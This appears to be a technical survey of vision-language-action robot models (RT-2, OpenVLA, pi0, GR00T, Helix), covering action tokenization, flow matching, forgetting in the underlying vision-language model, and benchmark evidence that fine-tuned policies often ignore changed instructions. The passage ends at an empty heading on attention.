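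The last column covers instructions that require knowledge missing from the demonstrations, such as "push coke can on top of heart" or "pick a healthy drink". Brohan and colleagues reported that RT-2 did more than three times as well as earlier policies. That is right for the PaLI-X version's overall average, but most of the gain comes from symbol tasks, where it succeeded 82% of the time compared with RT-1's 16%. On reasoning tasks it succeeded 46% of the time compared with 16%, slightly under three times RT-1's rate. The smaller PaLM-E version did better at arithmetic, which the team attributes to its different pretraining data.

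Lee recounts that Karol Hausman, a member of the team, became convinced when a robot obeyed an instruction to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, whose photo stood beside those of Tom Cruise and Snoop Dogg. The robot data had never included Taylor Swift. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 8 of 15 celebrity trials (53%), compared with 3 for RT-1 and about 5 expected from a robot that always delivered the can but picked the photo at random. That result is less impressive than the anecdote, and the evidence for symbols is much stronger.

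To find out where the improvement came from, the team trained the PaLI-X version in different ways and measured the average success rate in unfamiliar conditions.

| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, without the VLM's weights | 9% | not tried |
| VLM, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
| VLM, then robot data mixed with web data | 44% | 62% |

Brohan and colleagues call the method in the last row co-fine-tuning. While the network learns robot actions, it also keeps training on the captions and image questions from its earlier training. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. According to the team, the old data keeps the network from forgetting concepts it learned earlier.

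The ablation strongly supports starting from a VLM, since without one the success rate was 9%. The evidence for co-fine-tuning is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. It raised the larger model's success rate by ten points but the smaller model's by only two overall. The smaller model's success rate rose from 24% to 60% with easy new objects but fell from 50% to 29% against hard new backgrounds. With one to five trials per instruction, some of this may be noise.

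### New uses for old motions

The robot data covered a short list of skills: picking things up, putting one object near another, standing an object upright, knocking it over, opening and closing drawers, and putting things into containers or taking them out. RT-2 applied these skills to situations nobody had demonstrated. It chose the bowl with other fruit when told to put a strawberry into the correct bowl, and it chose the right bag of two when told to pick up the one about to fall off the table.

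Brohan and colleagues write that the robot "does not acquire any ability to perform new *motions*" from the web data, and that its physical skills stay within what the recordings contain. They report that RT-2 did poorly at tasks such as wiping with a towel, folding one, and grasping an object by its handle. In a separate setup for pushing blocks around a table, a small version of RT-2 identified and moved to the correct object when it was a pen or a banana, but did not account for how the object would move when pushed. The pen rolled off the table, and the arm pushed the banana far from its center of mass.

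This finding rests on examples of failure rather than a measured rate, and the team thinks the cause is a lack of variety in the robot data. It is therefore a result about RT-2's training set, and a policy trained on more varied demonstrations might still be able to combine them into something new.

### A plan in the same output

Brohan and colleagues also tried restoring the planner's sentence by fine-tuning the PaLM-E version for a few hundred more steps on data in which a short plan preceded each action. One training example pairs the instruction "I'm hungry" with the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" and eight action numbers. The drink example above comes from this variant, which wrote "pick 7up can" before its action.

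These plans look like the skill names that SayCan's planner chose. In SayCan, however, the name selected the controller, so the robot could not write "pick up the sponge" and run something else. Here one network produces the plan and then the movement, and they are connected only by having appeared together in training. Brohan and colleagues stress that RT-2, unlike SayCan, can see the scene while it plans. They report that the variant could follow more complicated requests, including finding something to use as a hammer (it chose a rock), but give no success rates. They also did not test whether editing the plans would change the movements. Later models that write out their reasoning make this test possible on a larger scale.

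### OpenVLA: the same recipe in the open

Google did not release RT-2's weights. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and other institutions built a public counterpart, which they describe in *OpenVLA* (2024). They released the weights, the training data and the code.

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and three parts. The first is a pair of vision networks that process the same image: SigLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, and DINOv2, which is better at spatial detail. The second is a small network, the projector, that converts their joint output into the format of a language model's input. The third is the language model, Meta's Llama 2, which outputs the action. These parts were trained together as a VLM named Prismatic before being trained on robot data.

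OpenVLA makes its action tokens the way RT-2 does, except that it sets the range of each quantity from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the recorded movements instead of from the minimum to the maximum, so that a few extreme movements don't stretch the bins. Llama reserves only 100 tokens for new uses, so the OpenVLA team overwrote the last 256 entries of Llama's vocabulary. OpenVLA outputs seven numbers because it has no flag for ending the attempt. Something outside the network has to decide when the task is over, which in a sense returns part of the stopping rule to the engineers.

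*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined recordings from many laboratories and robots and used them to train RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 with 55 billion parameters. The OpenVLA team took 970,000 episodes from a later, larger edition of this collection, selecting those with a single arm and a fixed outside camera. They left out web data at this stage and computed the loss only on the action tokens. Training took two weeks on 64 A100 chips and went through the data 27 times, whereas language models usually train on their data once or twice. The robot kept improving until the network predicted more than 95% of the training tokens correctly.

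Policies also did better when robot training could change the vision networks. VLM developers often freeze these networks to protect what they learned from the web. In early tests with two VLMs, policies succeeded 47% of the time with a frozen vision network and 80% with a trainable one. So the robot data changes how the model processes images as well as what it outputs.

#### The comparison with RT-2-X

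The team tested OpenVLA and RT-2-X on 29 tasks with two robots. On WidowX, a small arm at a toy sink, OpenVLA scored 70.6% and RT-2-X 50.6%. On the robot Google had used for RT-2, the scores were 85.0% and 78.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Two policies without a pretrained VLM, Octo and RT-1-X, scored between 18% and 34%. Both VLA models sometimes recovered from mistakes such as a loose grip, which at least resembles changing the means to reach an end.

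Part of the gap on WidowX comes from a flaw in the training data. Every demonstration in one of the main datasets began with an all-zero action, in which the robot did nothing. A network trained on this data often predicted zeros and froze. The OpenVLA team deleted the first step of each demonstration, and most of the freezing stopped. They could not retrain RT-2-X, so they had it execute its second most likely action every time. This helped a lot but probably still left RT-2-X at a disadvantage.

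The frozen robot illustrates what a policy learns from imitation. Its policy had learned that the next action in such scenes was often zero, and executing that action left it facing the same scene again. A policy that chose its movements to get the eggplant into the pot would have had no reason to stand still.

RT-2-X did better than OpenVLA on tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions, but only by 15.5 points to 14.5 out of 40. The OpenVLA team expected RT-2-X to do better because it was trained on more web data and continued training on that data through co-fine-tuning. On the Taylor Swift task, RT-2-X succeeded three times out of five, while OpenVLA and the small RT-1-X each succeeded twice. *OpenVLA* lists the value of mixing in web data as an open question.

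Some trials kept the scene fixed and changed only the instruction, for instance from the eggplant to the red bottle. OpenVLA scored 90% on these, RT-2-X 85% and Octo 40%. A robot that moved toward the right object and then failed earned half a point. So the typed goal steered the robot in these scenes for both VLA models, OpenVLA and RT-2-X, though there were only three pairs of objects and 30 trials per model.

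#### The cost of adaptation

A laboratory with a different robot can fine-tune OpenVLA on 10 to 150 demonstrations of a new task. Fine-tuning all the weights took 5 to 15 hours on eight A100 chips. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, took 10 to 15 hours on a single chip. LoRA trained 1.4% as many weights and succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning, a difference too small to be meaningful over 33 trials. Storing the weights at lower precision cut the memory needed to run the model to 7 gigabytes, which a gaming computer can provide.

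On six tabletop tasks with a Franka arm, the fine-tuned OpenVLA had an average success rate of 67.2%. The same VLM without the 970,000 robot episodes averaged 43.4%, so the robot data contributed a lot that the web data had not. Diffusion Policy, which learned only from the new demonstrations, averaged 48.5%. It was better at narrow tasks and much worse when the robot had to use the instruction to pick out one of several objects. For example, it poured corn into a pot every time, while OpenVLA succeeded half the time.

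OpenVLA produced about six actions per second on a good consumer graphics card, too slow for some two-armed robots, which need 50. When the team tried a storage format that slowed the model to 1.2 actions per second, success on WidowX fell from 71% to 58%. Success recovered when the robot finished each movement before the model predicted the next, which suggests that the policy had also learned the timing of its training data.

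### What open models achieve now

RT-2 and OpenVLA have been superseded, but much later work builds on them. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA as the starting point for many other models, and *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) is one of many studies that use it as their test model. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers directly. The new version, OpenVLA-OFT, also predicts several future actions at once.

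Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that this raised the average success rate on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1%, and that the model produced actions 26 times as fast. They find that most recent VLA models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a newer group has fewer than one billion and runs on consumer hardware. Training sets have grown to 20,000 hours of robot recordings, and some models also learn from video of people. Separate action modules have become the default in the leading systems. Binning is still in use, and so is the idea behind it. For example, a model named VLA-0 writes its actions as plain numbers in text, with no change to the VLM, and beats several more complicated designs on LIBERO.

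Open models are also easier to reproduce. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) presents a model built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with public data and code for both stages of its training.

A score of 97% on LIBERO is limited evidence that a model can handle new tasks or scenes, because developers fine-tune on 50 demonstrations of each task and then test on the same tasks. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores fail after small changes to the scene. Trained policies also scored poorly on RoboDojo, a wider set of simulated tasks. Open VLA models can now repeat practiced tasks very reliably and quickly, but they are much less dependable when the task or scene changes.

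### What became of the list of skills

An engineer could stop SayCan from knocking things over by deleting that skill from its list. RT-2 and OpenVLA have no such list, and each network uses the same weights to knock things over as it does for everything else. Restricting the output to valid action tokens would not prevent the behavior, since seven numbers with 256 values each allow about 72 quadrillion different movements. The engineer would have to remove demonstrations of the behavior and retrain the network, or build a separate filter that recognizes the motion before the arm completes it.

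The demonstrations still limit what the robot can do. Nobody had listed or demonstrated pushing a can onto a picture of a heart, so RT-2 meets the test for having lost this reassurance for tasks. But the recordings included pushing and placing, and there is no sign that RT-2 could make kinds of movement that the recordings lacked.

That limit offers some protection, because a robot that has never seen anyone use a knife will probably use one badly. But it is a weaker guarantee than a list, because the same sweep of the arm is harmless with an empty can and dangerous with a lit candle, and the web data lets the policy connect the word "candle" to a motion it learned on cans. The limit is also hard to inspect. A person can read SayCan's list before switching on the robot, whereas OpenVLA's limits are implicit in 970,000 recordings from 27 datasets and in what the network learned from them.

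## Separate action modules and what training erases

RT-2 and OpenVLA generate each number in a movement as a separate token, which is too slow for robots that need fast, fine control. A two-armed robot has about 14 joint and gripper values to set, often 50 times a second. At one token per value, a second of movement takes 700 tokens, generated one after another. OpenVLA generated about six actions per second, at seven tokens each, so at that rate it would need about 17 seconds to compute one second of movement.

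Compressing actions into fewer tokens helps, but not enough. The action tokenizer FAST uses a discrete cosine transform, which describes a smooth curve with a few numbers instead of listing every point, and then merges frequent patterns into single tokens. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) reports that $\pi_0$-FAST, a VLA model with this tokenizer, still needed about 750 milliseconds on a good consumer graphics card to generate one second of movement. It took twice as long as the paper's best model to clear a table, and it was often not precise enough to open a kitchen drawer.

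A design that attaches a second, smaller set of weights to the VLM, used only for movement, has largely replaced tokens in fast robots. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), from the company Physical Intelligence, introduced a version of this design and named the added weights the action expert.

### From noise to a movement

The expert in $\pi_0$ produces a chunk of 50 actions at once, which covers one second on a 50 Hz robot. The robot carries out the first 25 before the model computes a new chunk from new images, so what the cameras record can't change the motion for half a second at a time. RT-2 was much slower, but it received a new image before every action.

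The simplest way to train an action expert would be to have it output the chunk directly and penalize the squared distance from the demonstrator's actions. This works badly when demonstrators acted differently in the same situation. If half of them moved the gripper around a cup on the left and half on the right, the output with the lowest squared error is the average, which runs into the cup. *ACG* (2025) notes that flow matching can reproduce this variety. Flow matching trains the network to turn random noise into an action that resembles one of the demonstrations.

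Each training example mixes a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size. A number $\tau$ between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all action) sets the proportion:

$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$ and the observation $o$, meaning the images, the instruction and the positions of the joints. It has to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the action, $A-\epsilon$, and the loss is the squared error, averaged over recordings, noise and values of $\tau$:

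$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\big\|\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)-(A-\epsilon)\,\big\|^2$$

To produce a new chunk, the model starts from fresh noise at $\tau=0$ and takes ten steps of size $\delta=0.1$ along the predicted velocity:

$$A^{\tau+\delta}=A^{\tau}+\delta\,v_\theta(A^{\tau},o)$$

Black and colleagues write the target as $\epsilon-A$, but under their update rule this would move the sample away from the action, so the formulas here use the opposite sign.

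In the cup example, let −1 mean passing the cup on the left and +1 mean passing it on the right. Suppose a training example has the action +1, the noise −0.6 and $\tau=0.5$. The mixture is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2, and the target velocity is 1 − (−0.6) = 1.6. If the network predicts 1.3, the loss is 0.3² = 0.09.

The same mixture of 0.2 can also come from the action −1 with the noise 1.4, so the network cannot be right every time. The best it can do is predict the average target, which for these two actions is

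$$v(x,\tau)=\frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big)-x}{1-\tau}$$

where $x$ is the current value of the sample. The table follows this ideal network from a starting noise of 0.40 and shows every second step.

| $\tau$ | Sample | Predicted velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | +0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | +1.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | +1.81 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | – |

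At first the sample contains almost no information about the action, so the best prediction lies between the two routes and the sample drifts toward 0. About halfway through, a position slightly to the right becomes good evidence for +1, and the velocity carries the sample there. A sample that started from noise of −0.40 would end at −1. The gripper therefore goes around the cup instead of into it, but the side depends on a random number and isn't recorded in the instruction or in any text the model writes. In $\pi_0$ the same procedure moves up to 900 numbers at once.

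Black and colleagues train on values of $\tau$ close to 0 more often than on other values. These cases are harder because the mixture is mostly noise, so the network must work out the action from the images and the instruction.

The ten steps are fast because the VLM runs only once per chunk and the model reuses its results in every step. On the same kind of graphics card, $\pi_0$ takes 73 milliseconds in total: 14 to encode three camera images, 32 to process the rest of the observation and 27 to run all ten steps of the expert. *$\Delta$ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, a paper from October 2026, tries to cut this further by starting from the actions the robot has just executed instead of from noise.

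$\pi_0$ also did much better than OpenVLA on robots. Black and colleagues trained OpenVLA on their own data and compared the two models on five tasks, such as folding shirts and bagging groceries. $\pi_0$ was nearly perfect at folding shirts and at the easier version of clearing a table, while OpenVLA struggled, which the team attributes to its lack of action chunks. $\pi_0$ had trained for longer, but a version trained for no more steps than OpenVLA also beat it.

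### What passes between the parts

Like SayCan's controllers, an action expert handles movement while another part of the system handles language. How separate the two parts are depends on what passes between them and on whether training changes both.

In $\pi_0$, the expert and the VLM are two sets of weights in one network. At every layer, the expert takes in the VLM's internal features through attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other. The VLM receives nothing from the expert while the robot is running. *$\pi_{0.5}$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) keeps this arrangement, but the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then produces the movements for it. By design, the user's instruction affects the movements only through the subtask.

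The loss for $\pi_{0.5}$ is the next-token loss plus $\alpha$ times the flow-matching loss. For the first 280,000 training steps, $\alpha$ is 0, there is no expert, and the VLM learns from FAST tokens, web data and subtask labels. The team then adds an expert with random weights, sets $\alpha$ to 10 and trains both for another 80,000 steps. The finished model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

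*GR00T N1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots. It calls the VLM "System 2" and the action module "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow and fast thinking. The action module takes features from the VLM's 12th layer, because features from a middle layer were faster to compute and led to more successful policies than those from the last layer. The paper says the two systems are "jointly trained end-to-end", but it also says the language part of the VLM stayed frozen while training changed the vision part and the action module.

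The split is clearest in *Helix*, a model that the company Figure built for its humanoid robots. The VLM and a small policy run on separate chips inside the robot. Several times a second, the VLM condenses the scene and the command into one vector (a list of numbers) and puts it in shared memory. The policy combines the latest vector with camera images that it processes itself, and controls the upper body, including the fingers. It outputs movements directly instead of using flow matching. It also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, so the network learns when to stop.

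| | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1 | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | about 3 billion parameters | 1.34 billion | 7 billion |
| Action part | 300 million | about 0.9 billion | 80 million |
| How often the VLM runs | once per chunk, less often for subtasks | 10 Hz | 7–9 Hz |
| Rate of movement | 50 Hz | 120 Hz | 200 Hz |
| What passes to the action part | features from every layer, and a subtask in words | features from one layer | one vector |
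| How it produces movements | flow matching, 10 steps | flow matching, 4 steps | direct output |
| Trained together | in the second stage | yes, except for the VLM's language part | yes |

Kadam and Parsa reasonably count $\pi_0$ as a single network and GR00T N1 as two coupled systems. A more useful distinction for someone inspecting the robot is that $\pi_{0.5}$ passes a sentence to its action module, while the other two pass only numbers that have no meaning outside the trained network. But the action module in $\pi_{0.5}$ also receives features that nobody can read, computed from the same images.

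### Why action training damages the VLM

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. A VLM stores its knowledge of charts, signs and foreign languages in the same weights that robot training adjusts, and the robot training objective has no term for preserving that knowledge. Training will therefore make an adjustment that slightly improves the predicted movements even if it ruins the model's answers about charts.

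*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage with twelve tests of answering questions about images. Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA was built from, scored 42.5 on a test of reading text in photographs and 54.6 on one about science diagrams. OpenVLA scored 0 on both and on eight of the other ten tests.

Guessing would earn some points on the multiple-choice tests, so these zeros probably mean that OpenVLA had stopped giving answers in any usable form. The scores show that it can no longer answer questions, but they don't show that it lost everything it knew, and it still chose the right object by name in most trials. Losing the ability to answer still matters for oversight, because nobody can ask such a robot what it sees or what it is about to do.

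The action tokens seem to be part of the cause. Hancock and colleagues tested Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter VLM from Google, before any robot training. It assigned much higher probabilities to robot actions written in words than to the same actions written in rarely used tokens. The researchers argue that the unfamiliar format leads engineers to retrain all the weights, and that this overwrites what the model had already learned.

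A new action expert can also disrupt the VLM during training. Training sends gradients backward through the network, and these determine how each weight changes to reduce the error. The expert starts with random weights, which cause most of its early errors, but the gradients from those errors also change the VLM. Driess and colleagues think this is why $\pi_0$ picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

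*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) provides some evidence against such losses, but it concerns models that are already VLA models when they learn more tasks in sequence. Its findings are compatible with heavy losses earlier, when a VLM first learns to act.

### Three remedies

#### Mixing in web data

RT-2's co-fine-tuning was an early version of this remedy, and $\pi_{0.5}$ uses it in both stages of training. When Black and colleagues left the web data out of training, $\pi_{0.5}$'s average performance on household tasks did not change significantly. But it became significantly worse at picking out objects that a user named if they were of a kind missing from the robot data, such as a funnel or a pill bottle. We would expect both results if the web data preserves knowledge of things and the robot data supplies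 the movements.

Adding web data to training doesn't preserve everything the VLM could do. On the tests by Hancock and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ scored only 10.0 for reading text in photographs and 5.1 for charts. They conclude that web data does not guarantee that a model won't forget. That is probably right, but their comparison does not include the VLM that $\pi_{0.5}$ started from, so it cannot show how much was lost. MolmoAct, another model trained with web data, did well on charts (55.9) but almost completely failed on science diagrams (2.0). Web data is also expensive to train on, and engineers have to find the right proportion by trial and error.

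#### Blocking the gradients

Driess and colleagues still let the expert use the VLM's features but stop its gradients from reaching the VLM, so training the expert cannot alter those features. They call this method knowledge insulation. With this change alone, nothing would train the VLM to represent information useful for movement, so they train it at the same time to predict the actions as FAST tokens. They discard this slow output when the robot runs.

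The resulting model followed instructions better than $\pi_0$ and learned much faster. $\pi_0$ needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform similarly at clearing a table. Predicting both kinds of action added only about 20% to the cost of training. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, the advantage over $\pi_0$ was small (0.55 ± 0.09 compared with 0.49 ± 0.09). Driess and colleagues also found that models trained with web data could follow instructions well without the block, so the two remedies partly overlap in effect. They add that instruction following is "still far from perfect". Physical Intelligence kept the method in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), which has a larger VLM and an expert of 860 million parameters.

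Freezing the VLM completely would protect it even better. Driess and colleagues tried this and report 0% performance, because a VLM that has never trained on robot data does not represent what the expert needs. NVIDIA froze the whole VLM in both stages of training GR00T N1.5 and reports better generalization and language following than with N1. It is hard to say exactly why the results differ, but NVIDIA used a different VLM, and the action module in N1 was already about three times the size of $\pi_0$'s expert, so it may rely less on the VLM. The failure that Driess and colleagues found is therefore best taken as specific to their VLM and expert.

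#### Writing actions as ordinary language

Hancock and colleagues removed the special tokens instead. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 rewrite a set of robot recordings as text, with a subtask, a rough motion plan ("move down and slightly forward") and then the distances as ordinary numbers. They trained Gemma 3 on this text with LoRA, so its original weights stayed unchanged. To test whether the wording mattered, they trained a second copy the same way but replaced the action digits with rarely used tokens.

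| Model | Text in photographs | Science diagrams | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, before robot training | 68.9 | 78.5 | 55.1 |
| LoRA, actions in rare tokens | 64.2 | 74.1 | 41.8 |
| LoRA, actions in words | 64.9 | 74.0 | 58.3 |

The model that wrote actions in words kept over 85% of Gemma's performance, and the copy with rare tokens did too on most tests. LoRA was therefore the main reason the models forgot so little, as the team acknowledges. But the wording did affect how well the robot performed. When the instruction was to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a character from *Pokémon*, the model that used words succeeded in 60% of trials and the copy with rare tokens in 30%. The two models had kept about the same knowledge of images, but the one that used words applied it more often when moving the robot. A good score on image questions is thus weak evidence that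 the knowledge affects what the robot does.

This approach was slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle of output. The robot also could not rotate its gripper, and a separate copy of Gemini had to determine when each subtask was finished. OpenVLA did better on simple tasks from the training data, probably because it was trained on far more recordings.

A strong enough general model may not need robot training at all, which would avoid the loss of earlier abilities that such training can cause. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra generates gripper commands from camera images and corrects them using feedback. Its average success rate on RoboDojo was more than three times that of $\pi_{0.5}$, but they note that its response time and running costs are still obstacles. For an arm that needs 50 commands a second, an action expert remains the practical choice.

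Engineers can also try to restore the lost abilities after training. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes doing this by merging parameters, without training the models further.

### Which parts engineers can still replace

SayCan's engineers could replace FLAN with PaLM without changing the controllers, because both language models worked with the same list of skill names. The VLM inside a VLA model can't be replaced this way. Figure writes that separating Helix's two systems lets it "iterate on each system separately", and this is true of their design, since each can have its own inputs and architecture. But in training, gradients run from the policy through the shared vector into the VLM, so the two parts adapt to each other. A new VLM would send vectors that the old policy had never learned to use.

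Newer versions of these models use new VLMs. Physical Intelligence moved to Gemma 3 for $\pi_{0.6}$ and retrained the entire model on robot data. NVIDIA put a different VLM, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, into GR00T N1.7, together with a 32-layer action module. Even a frozen VLM can't simply be swapped for another, because the action module was trained to work with that particular network's features.

How much engineers can learn by checking the parts separately depends on how the model was trained. If they test a VLM and then train all of it on robot data, the test results are a poor guide to the finished robot, as OpenVLA's zeros illustrate. If they freeze the VLM, as in GR00T N1.5, its answers to questions about images stay the same, but engineers can't tell from those answers what the action module will do with its features. Blocking the gradients lets engineers retrain the action module without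 altering the VLM, but any change to the VLM still alters the features on which every movement depends.

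## Whether the instruction still decides what the robot does

When the OpenVLA team kept a scene fixed and changed only the instruction, their model scored 90%, but they tried only three pairs of objects. Other researchers have since run this kind of test on many more scenes, mostly with policies fine-tuned on a small set of tasks. In those tests, the instruction often had little effect on which object the robot went for.

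### Asking for another object in the same scene

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues used LIBERO-Object, ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up a grocery item and puts it in a basket. Each scene holds six items. The team left the items in place and changed the noun in the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The robot could see and reach the milk, and its training included picking up milk in another scene. The team tested the VLA models $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7, along with FastWAM and LingBot-VA, two "world-action models" that also learn to predict how the camera image will change. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot clearly went for an object, and the percentage in which it finished the task with that object.

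| Setting | Model | Went for requested object | Finished with it | Went for original object | Finished with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
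| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Of the four policies, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed instructions most often, but even it went for the requested item in only about one trial in eight. All six real-robot scenes contained the same six objects in different arrangements, so the policies had apparently learned to recognize the arrangement and fetch whatever usually went with it.

Two other benchmarks gave similar results. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced 50 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes. $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the faster successor to OpenVLA, the rates were 0.4% and 78.6%. In the part of the benchmark most like the grocery test, $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the requested object 11.4% of the time, close to the 13.0% above.

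Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, broke the failures down by what had changed in the instruction. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 93.8% of trials with the original tasks and 21.4% with 59 new tasks in the same layouts. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, the robot succeeded on 29.3% of trials. When it named a different place to put the object, the robot failed all 260 trials.

Telling the robot not to do a task also fails to stop it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports that $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials when "do not" preceded the instruction, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. Demonstrations rarely come with instructions that forbid something, so the policy presumably never learned how "not" should change its movements. An operator therefore can't rely on such an instruction to keep a robot away from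 something.

### When the scene gives the task away

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a rusty lamp next to a volcano, and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. Fang and colleagues ran the same test with an empty instruction. The table shows $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rates in percent on the four LIBERO suites.

| Text given to $\pi_{0.5}$ | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
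|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| Random sentence | 66.4 | 64.9 | 11.7 | 78.6 |
| No text | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |

The model that barely responded to "milk" in LIBERO-Object lost nearly all its success in LIBERO-Goal when it got a random sentence, mostly because the two suites pair scenes with tasks differently. According to *LIBERO* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) lists a cabinet, a stove, a wine rack and a bowl among the objects. The robot may have to open a drawer, turn on the stove or put the bowl somewhere, and only the instruction indicates which.

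In LIBERO-Object, every task has its own scene. The object lists in *Encoded but Not in Control* show that each grocery item appears in six of the ten scenes but is the target in only one. A policy can therefore learn to pick up the ketchup whenever a certain mix of groceries is present. In the training data, the robot also leaves the milk in place in five scenes and picks it up in one.

If a scene allows ten equally common tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction can do the right one at most 10% of the time on average. The scores of 11.7% and 10.2% on LIBERO-Goal are close to that limit.

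Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, confirmed this by training a VLA model on images alone. It reached 99.6% on LIBERO-Object, slightly more than the 98.8% of the same design trained with instructions, and 9.8% on LIBERO-Goal. They explain the difference with an inequality from information theory. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. Then

$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\;\le\; H(\ell\mid v)$$

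The left side is how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other beyond what the scene already reveals. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, the right side is $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. With one task per scene it is zero, so the demonstrations contain no evidence that changing the instruction should change the movement. A network that ignores the instruction then fits the training data as well as one that follows it.

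The pairing does not explain why $\pi_{0.5}$ lost a third of its success on LIBERO-Object when given a random sentence, because the image-only model shows that the scene held enough information there. Most likely the strange text disrupted a network that had always received sensible sentences. This effect varies widely between models. With an empty instruction on LIBERO-Object, Grant and colleagues measured success rates of 96.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 31.6% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 0% for SmolVLA, a small open model. Their figure for $\pi_{0.5}$ is well below Fang's 56.6%, perhaps because they used a single starting arrangement for each task.

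If success drops when nonsense text replaces the instruction, this can mean that the policy depends on the instruction or only that unusual input disrupts it. Asking for a different object avoids this ambiguity, because the new instruction resembles those in the training data as closely as the original does.

Even success on LIBERO-Goal is weak evidence that a policy understands instructions. In *LangGap*, $\pi_{0.5}$ failed every time on certain changed destinations, including some in the LIBERO-Goal scene. The policy can apparently use a sentence to select one of ten practiced tasks, but not to combine a familiar object with a new destination.

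### Reading and changing the network from inside

#### Probes

Fine-tuning does not seem to erase the name of the requested object from the network. Jiang and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays unchanged. They averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words and trained a probe to predict which object the instruction named. The probe was right on almost every case it had not been trained on, both before and after fine-tuning.

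This shows only that the network does not lose the name altogether. The probe reads from the positions where the word "milk" entered the network, so finding the word there is unsurprising. The result does not show that the name reaches the part that produces movements, or that this part uses it. Grant and colleagues found the goal somewhat harder to identify from $\pi_{0.5}$'s action expert (62.6% accuracy) than from its VLM (76.4%).

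Probes may still be useful for monitoring. *Encoded but Not in Control* describes how Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) decoded object and action states from OpenVLA so that a separate symbolic system could track them. But a monitor that displays "requested object: milk" would be falsely reassuring if the arm were reaching for the ketchup.

#### Unfinished actions

Jiang and colleagues used the layerwise action lens to examine a stage of processing closer to the movement. They took activations from the middle of the action module and passed them directly to the model's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. They then measured the squared distance between the resulting movement and the one predicted under the original instruction. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence generally changed the prediction most, a request for another visible object changed it less, and a request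 for an absent object changed it least.

The text therefore affects how the models compute actions. However, squared distance doesn't measure direction, so a 3 cm shift toward the milk gets the same score as a 3 cm shift away from it. The team also used only one successful run per model, so the ordering is suggestive at best.

#### Attention

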